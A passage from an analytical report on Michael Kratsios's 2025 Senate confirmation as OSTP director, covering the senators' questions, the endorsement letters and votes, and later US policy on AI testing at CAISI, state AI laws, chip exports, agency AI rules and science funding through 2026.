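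Peters objected that agencies across the government were dismissing people because they were on probation, with no evidence that anyone had evaluated how well they did their jobs. He said the agencies had fired excellent employees who were on probation only because they had just been promoted. "Congratulations, you did a great job. You are now fired," he said. Kratsios replied that if he was involved in future, he would stress the importance of scientific advice at the agencies.

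The evidence mostly favours Peters. Axios (2025) noted media reports of cuts to NASA's probationary staff, a group that included people recently promoted or transferred. Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF Begins Reinstating Some Probationary Employees After Mass Layoffs* that, three days after the hearing, NSF had begun to take some people back and its union expected up to 30 to return. An agency that had assessed its staff carefully would be less likely to reverse firings within days, although legal challenges may also have played a part.

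It is harder to judge how much the firings helped China, and the Democrats offered no estimate. NSF mostly gives out grants, so losing some of its staff does not directly close laboratories. But it may leave fewer people, with less expertise, to choose which projects to fund, which would undermine the careful allocation that Kratsios had told Schmitt was essential.

Blunt Rochester and Peters both spoke as if NIST had already fired its scientists, but it was still only preparing to. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had reported on 19 February that the agency would cut 497 people and that this would gut the AI Safety Institute, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that officials had not settled the final number. Recent hires were especially important in AI because the government had only lately begun recruiting experts in large numbers.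 Lawfare notes that the Biden White House had counted 250 such hires across the government by October 2024.

Klobuchar asked in writing about NIST's new AI experts, and Kratsios replied that OSTP does not control hiring. He added that he would use "all resources--federal and nonfederal" to keep America ahead. He gave Markey almost the same answer about workforce cuts in general. When Schatz asked whether he would advocate hiring or rehiring AI experts at NIST, Kratsios said he would assess whether NIST had the expertise it needed.

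On 3 March, the day his written answers were due, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices handling the CHIPS Act and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). The AI experts Klobuchar was worried about therefore seem to have kept their jobs in that round. Kratsios had repeatedly told senators that NIST should do the measurement work behind AI testing, and he could have said that the agency needed to keep the people who do that work.

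### Could he have promised more?

Kratsios could not have guaranteed NSF's budget or anyone's job, but Baldwin and Cantwell were asking for his judgment, and he could have told them that a two-thirds cut would be a mistake. He told Moran that he intended to set research budget priorities with OMB, so he expected to have a say in them.

He had good reason to hold back. A nominee who publicly opposes a cut before the White House has proposed it may not be consulted about it, and presidents expect advisers to disagree in private. But his assurances were little help to senators deciding how to vote, because he promised to speak up for science without saying what he would ask for.

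Kratsios made his strongest commitment to federal research in a written answer to Sullivan, who had not mentioned cuts. He promised to "champion support for fundamental science at agencies like NSF and DOE" (the Department of Energy). That is firmer than anything he told Cantwell about NSF, but he could keep the promise and still accept a much smaller budget.

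## Reactions, the Senate votes and the record in office

At the end of the hearing, Cruz entered 17 letters supporting the two nominees into the record, most of them evidently for Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee lists letters from technology and telecoms associations, drone companies, quantum computing groups, universities, conservative organizations and the Order of AHEPA, a Greek-American association. It lists no letters opposing either man.

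The support was less independent than the number of letters suggests. Nineteen associations signed a joint letter on 27 January 2025, and two of them, the Council on Competitiveness and ACT, also wrote separately afterwards. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, signed both the joint letter and one from conservatives. The joint letter, published by the virtual-reality trade group XRA (2025), predicted that Kratsios would "drive essential technology initiatives that bolster U.S. leadership". A letter from company founders and investors contains the same phrase, so somebody had probably circulated a draft. Such coordination is ordinary in lobbying, but it makes the letters better evidence of his standing in the industry than of what each signatory expected from him.

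The signatories of the founders' letter, reproduced in Travel Tech's *Nomination Endorsement for White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Leadership* (2025), include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator; and Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States. The letter praises Kratsios's first-term work on AI and quantum science and his record of supporting entrepreneurs. Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models, but Clark's signature does not show that he approved of Kratsios's views on testing. The letter dates from January, before Kratsios had given senators those views, and it does not mention testing or safety.

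Conservatives tied the nomination more closely to Trump's programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter in Support of Michael Kratsios's Nomination to Lead OSTP* (2025) called him the right person to coordinate work on government efficiency and on spreading AI through federal agencies. The signatories included the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist.

The letter from the Association of American Universities was just as warm, although universities had more to lose from the administration's plans for science. AAU (2025) called Kratsios "an experienced hand" and said Washington needed to empower scientists and engineers. The letter, dated 7 February, predates the dismissals at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and does not mention budgets.

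After the hearing, business groups repeated their support for Kratsios. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called him "a superb choice", and Bradley (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, urged quick consideration of his nomination. The Federation of American Scientists was more cautious. Its *FAS Statement on Michael Kratsios' OSTP Hearing* found "encouragement" in his words and record but warned that the country could not afford to give up federal research investment, the training of scientists or expert advice to policymakers. The statement did not ask senators to confirm him.

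### What AI safety groups said

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed Kratsios on 30 January 2025, almost four weeks before his hearing. MacKenzie's *ARI Endorses Trump Tech Appointees* lists him with four other nominees. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the confirmation hearings already showed that the administration would give priority to American AI standards that let the industry flourish "while mitigating risks". He based this on other nominees' hearings, chiefly that of Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary.

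ARI appears to have been the only AI safety group to take a public position on Kratsios. The Center for AI Policy, Encode and the Future of Life Institute joined ARI in a letter to senators supporting Lutnick for commerce secretary, according to Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025). The groups praised his support for export controls and for standard setting at NIST. Their focus on Lutnick made sense because the commerce secretary oversees both.

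Supporters of the AI Safety Institute also appealed directly to the White House. More than 20 technology entrepreneurs argued in a letter, publicized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute helped start-ups by advancing basic research and setting standards. According to *Senate Confirms Leaders for NIH and OSTP* (Zhang, 2025), when OSTP asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan, technology organizations recommended keeping the institute intact and giving it a basis in law to test models for security risks.

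### The votes

The committee approved Kratsios on 12 March 2025 by 24 votes to 4. All 15 Republicans and nine of the 13 Democrats, including Cantwell, supported him. E&E News' *Trump science adviser nominee clears committee* names the four opponents as Markey, Schatz, Kim and Blunt Rochester. Meador's nomination drew eight opposing votes in the same session, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Approves 14 Bills and Advances Two Nominations*.

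None of the four seems to have explained the vote publicly, but each had reason to be dissatisfied with his answers: Markey and Schatz on AI safeguards, Kim on basic research, and Blunt Rochester on the firing of scientists.

Cantwell questioned him sharply at the hearing but voted for him because, Zhang reports, she believed he was committed to the National Quantum Initiative and to investments under the CHIPS and Science Act, and understood what technology investment meant for national security. He had been less definite about the CHIPS Act himself, deferring to the commerce secretary on existing agreements with chipmakers. When Klobuchar asked whether he would commit to funding research at the levels Congress had authorized, he said he would work with the president, according to FABBS's *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate*.

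On 25 March the full Senate confirmed Kratsios by 74 votes to 25. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) lists 20 Democrats and one independent, Angus King of Maine, in favour. Peters, who had supported Kratsios in committee, was not among them. The Senate also voted that day on Jay Bhattacharya, the nominee to lead the National Institutes of Health, who received no Democratic votes, and Martin Makary, the nominee to lead the Food and Drug Administration, who received three.

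By that standard Kratsios had broad support, though more of the Democratic caucus voted against him than for him. Democrats on the commerce committee, who had questioned him, backed him by eight votes to five, while the rest of the caucus opposed him by 20 to 13. His answers may have reassured the committee members, or senators who choose a technology committee may be more inclined to like a technology official. Republicans could have confirmed him without any Democratic votes, so a Democrat who voted yes gave up little except the chance to protest.

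The White House collected congratulations in *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025). Most were from Republicans and trade associations, but one was from Sethuraman Panchanathan, the director of the National Science Foundation. He resigned a month later, shortly before the White House sent Congress its budget request.

### Model testing after the AI Safety Institute

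Kratsios had wanted NIST to work on the measurement science behind AI testing, and it kept that job. In June 2025 Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it inside NIST. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with companies.

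The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Kratsios co-wrote it, so it is better evidence of his position than Lutnick's decision. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks and called for more research on how to measure AI systems. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. This settled the question Kratsios had left open when Cruz complained about a "Trojan horse". NIST would keep measuring models but pay less attention to the social harms that Cruz thought it should not study.

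Kratsios presented the plan to a Senate subcommittee that September in a written statement, *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025). He wrote that the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". The statement covers exports, building permits and AI education but does not mention NIST, CAISI or model evaluation, which he had stressed in February. It is short, so the omission is weak evidence that he had lost interest. But members of both parties were still asking him about the administration's plans for CAISI in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

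Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, and CAISI's head resigned the next month. Only Congress, not an executive order, can give the centre the permanent legal basis that technology groups had requested in 2025. In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* that the administration's usual defence was that the leading AI companies could police themselves. Kratsios's answers in February 2025 were compatible with that view, since he had supported tests without saying that anyone should have to run them.

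### From a patchwork to lawsuits

At the hearing, Kratsios agreed with Moreno that a single federal standard made sense, using privacy as his example. By September 2025 he was applying the argument to AI, asking senators to prevent "balkanized rulemaking that chokes product adoption". He thought Congress could do this by applying the principles that govern interstate commerce.

He also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, as he had in his written answer to Luján. Under Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the government to waive or modify a federal rule that stood in the way of an AI product. Cruz told the subcommittee that a waiver would last two years and that the company would have to agree to reduce risks to health and consumers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). The bill would put OSTP, an advisory office, in charge of the programme, giving it unusual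 influence over other agencies' rules.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over certain AI laws. Kratsios defended the order before the House science committee the following month. According to Scientific American, he said that making entrepreneurs "comply with 50 different sets of AI rules" was bad for innovation and that he doubted anyone on the committee supported it. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the order was unconstitutional because it let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome.

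The order also required Kratsios and Sacks to draft a recommendation for a federal law. According to AIP, Kratsios told the House committee that such a law should leave alone otherwise lawful state action on child safety, AI computing and data infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions would limit the law's reach, but they do not cover, for example, state rules on how companies test advanced models.

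The administration began challenging state rules before there was a federal law to replace them, although Kratsios had blamed the patchwork of state privacy laws on the lack of a federal law. An executive order does not override state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless the Justice Department wins in court or Congress acts. But a state may hesitate to pass a new law if it expects a federal lawsuit.

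OSTP later published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which proposed measures such as faster approval for AI infrastructure. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Kratsios, objects that this would leave communities without means to resist data centres. Congress has not adopted the administration's approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. None would override stronger state laws, so the patchwork of state laws would remain even if Congress passed all three.

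### Chips for China

Kratsios complained in 2025 that the government restricted chip sales without enforcing the restrictions. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network involving at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, including the H200. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds.

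This was the second reversal of the year. In April 2025 the administration had begun requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. In July it agreed to grant the licences. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though it is a generation behind Nvidia's best.

Supporters of the sales argue that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, they will depend on them and have less reason to develop their own. That resembles Kratsios's case for making American AI the world's default. But in May 2025 he had made an exception for China, which is hard to reconcile with the H200 decision. The decision fits more easily with his vaguer remark that July about the "highest end" of semiconductors, because officials can say a chip no longer qualifies once a better one is released.

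The Commerce Department and the president decide on export licences, and Kratsios's advice is not public. His office has done more to promote exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the government to help companies sell packages of American AI abroad, and Kratsios told senators that OSTP was supporting the Commerce Department as it asked companies what the packages should contain.

### "High impact" in the government's own rules

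OMB issued new rules for agencies' use of AI on 3 April 2025, nine days after the Senate confirmed Kratsios. The rules keep the public lists of AI uses that he had defended at the hearing. They also create a category called "high-impact AI", the term he had suggested to Peters, but their definition differs from his.

An AI system counts as high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, regardless of how much it improves a service. Parole software in a single prison would therefore count, while a chatbot for routine tax questions probably would not. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and give affected people a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

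In substance, this is much closer to the risk levels Peters had proposed. Officials must have drafted most of the rules before Kratsios took office, so the shared term may be a coincidence. Still, the government has stricter requirements for its own riskiest uses of AI than his answers had suggested, and it accepts compulsory testing when it is the user.

### Money for science

Legislators from both parties rejected the deep cut to NSF that the White House requested in May 2025. The spending law that Trump signed in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before.

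Agencies can cancel grants they have already awarded, so the appropriation does not reflect all the damage. Baldwin told Kratsios in September 2025 that the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in NSF grants and $8.9 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health. She said the administration's support for American AI meant nothing if it was "cutting the legs out from under our researchers".

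There is no public sign that Kratsios opposed the cuts, but a presidential adviser would be expected to keep any objections private. In public, he has focused on changing how the government funds research. In November 2025 he helped introduce the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department and its national laboratories are to use their data to train AI models for scientific discovery. In July 2026 he released a report on reforming federal research, which Edwards (2026) describes in *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) says that two White House documents released that summer could disrupt how federal money is divided among scientists and projects.

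In an October 2026 *New York Times* interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Kratsios argued that science was slowing down and that the private sector should play a larger part in it, according to Donovan's *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026). He had already told Kim in 2025 that the growth of private research funding was good for the country. Donovan considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak and warns that others can easily turn the argument against science. Even if science is slowing down, it does not follow that the government should spend less, since harder discoveries may also cost more.

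### Who directs White House AI policy

Kratsios was still OSTP's director in November 2026, and in September he had attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. But Trump announced that month that he would appoint an AI "czar", an informal title for a White House official who leads on one subject. Gold saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's image after several weeks of bad publicity.

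The White House AI job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Seven weeks later, Clayton was also about to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The AI job does not require Senate confirmation, so senators had no hearing like Kratsios's in February 2025 to question Clayton about AI before he started.
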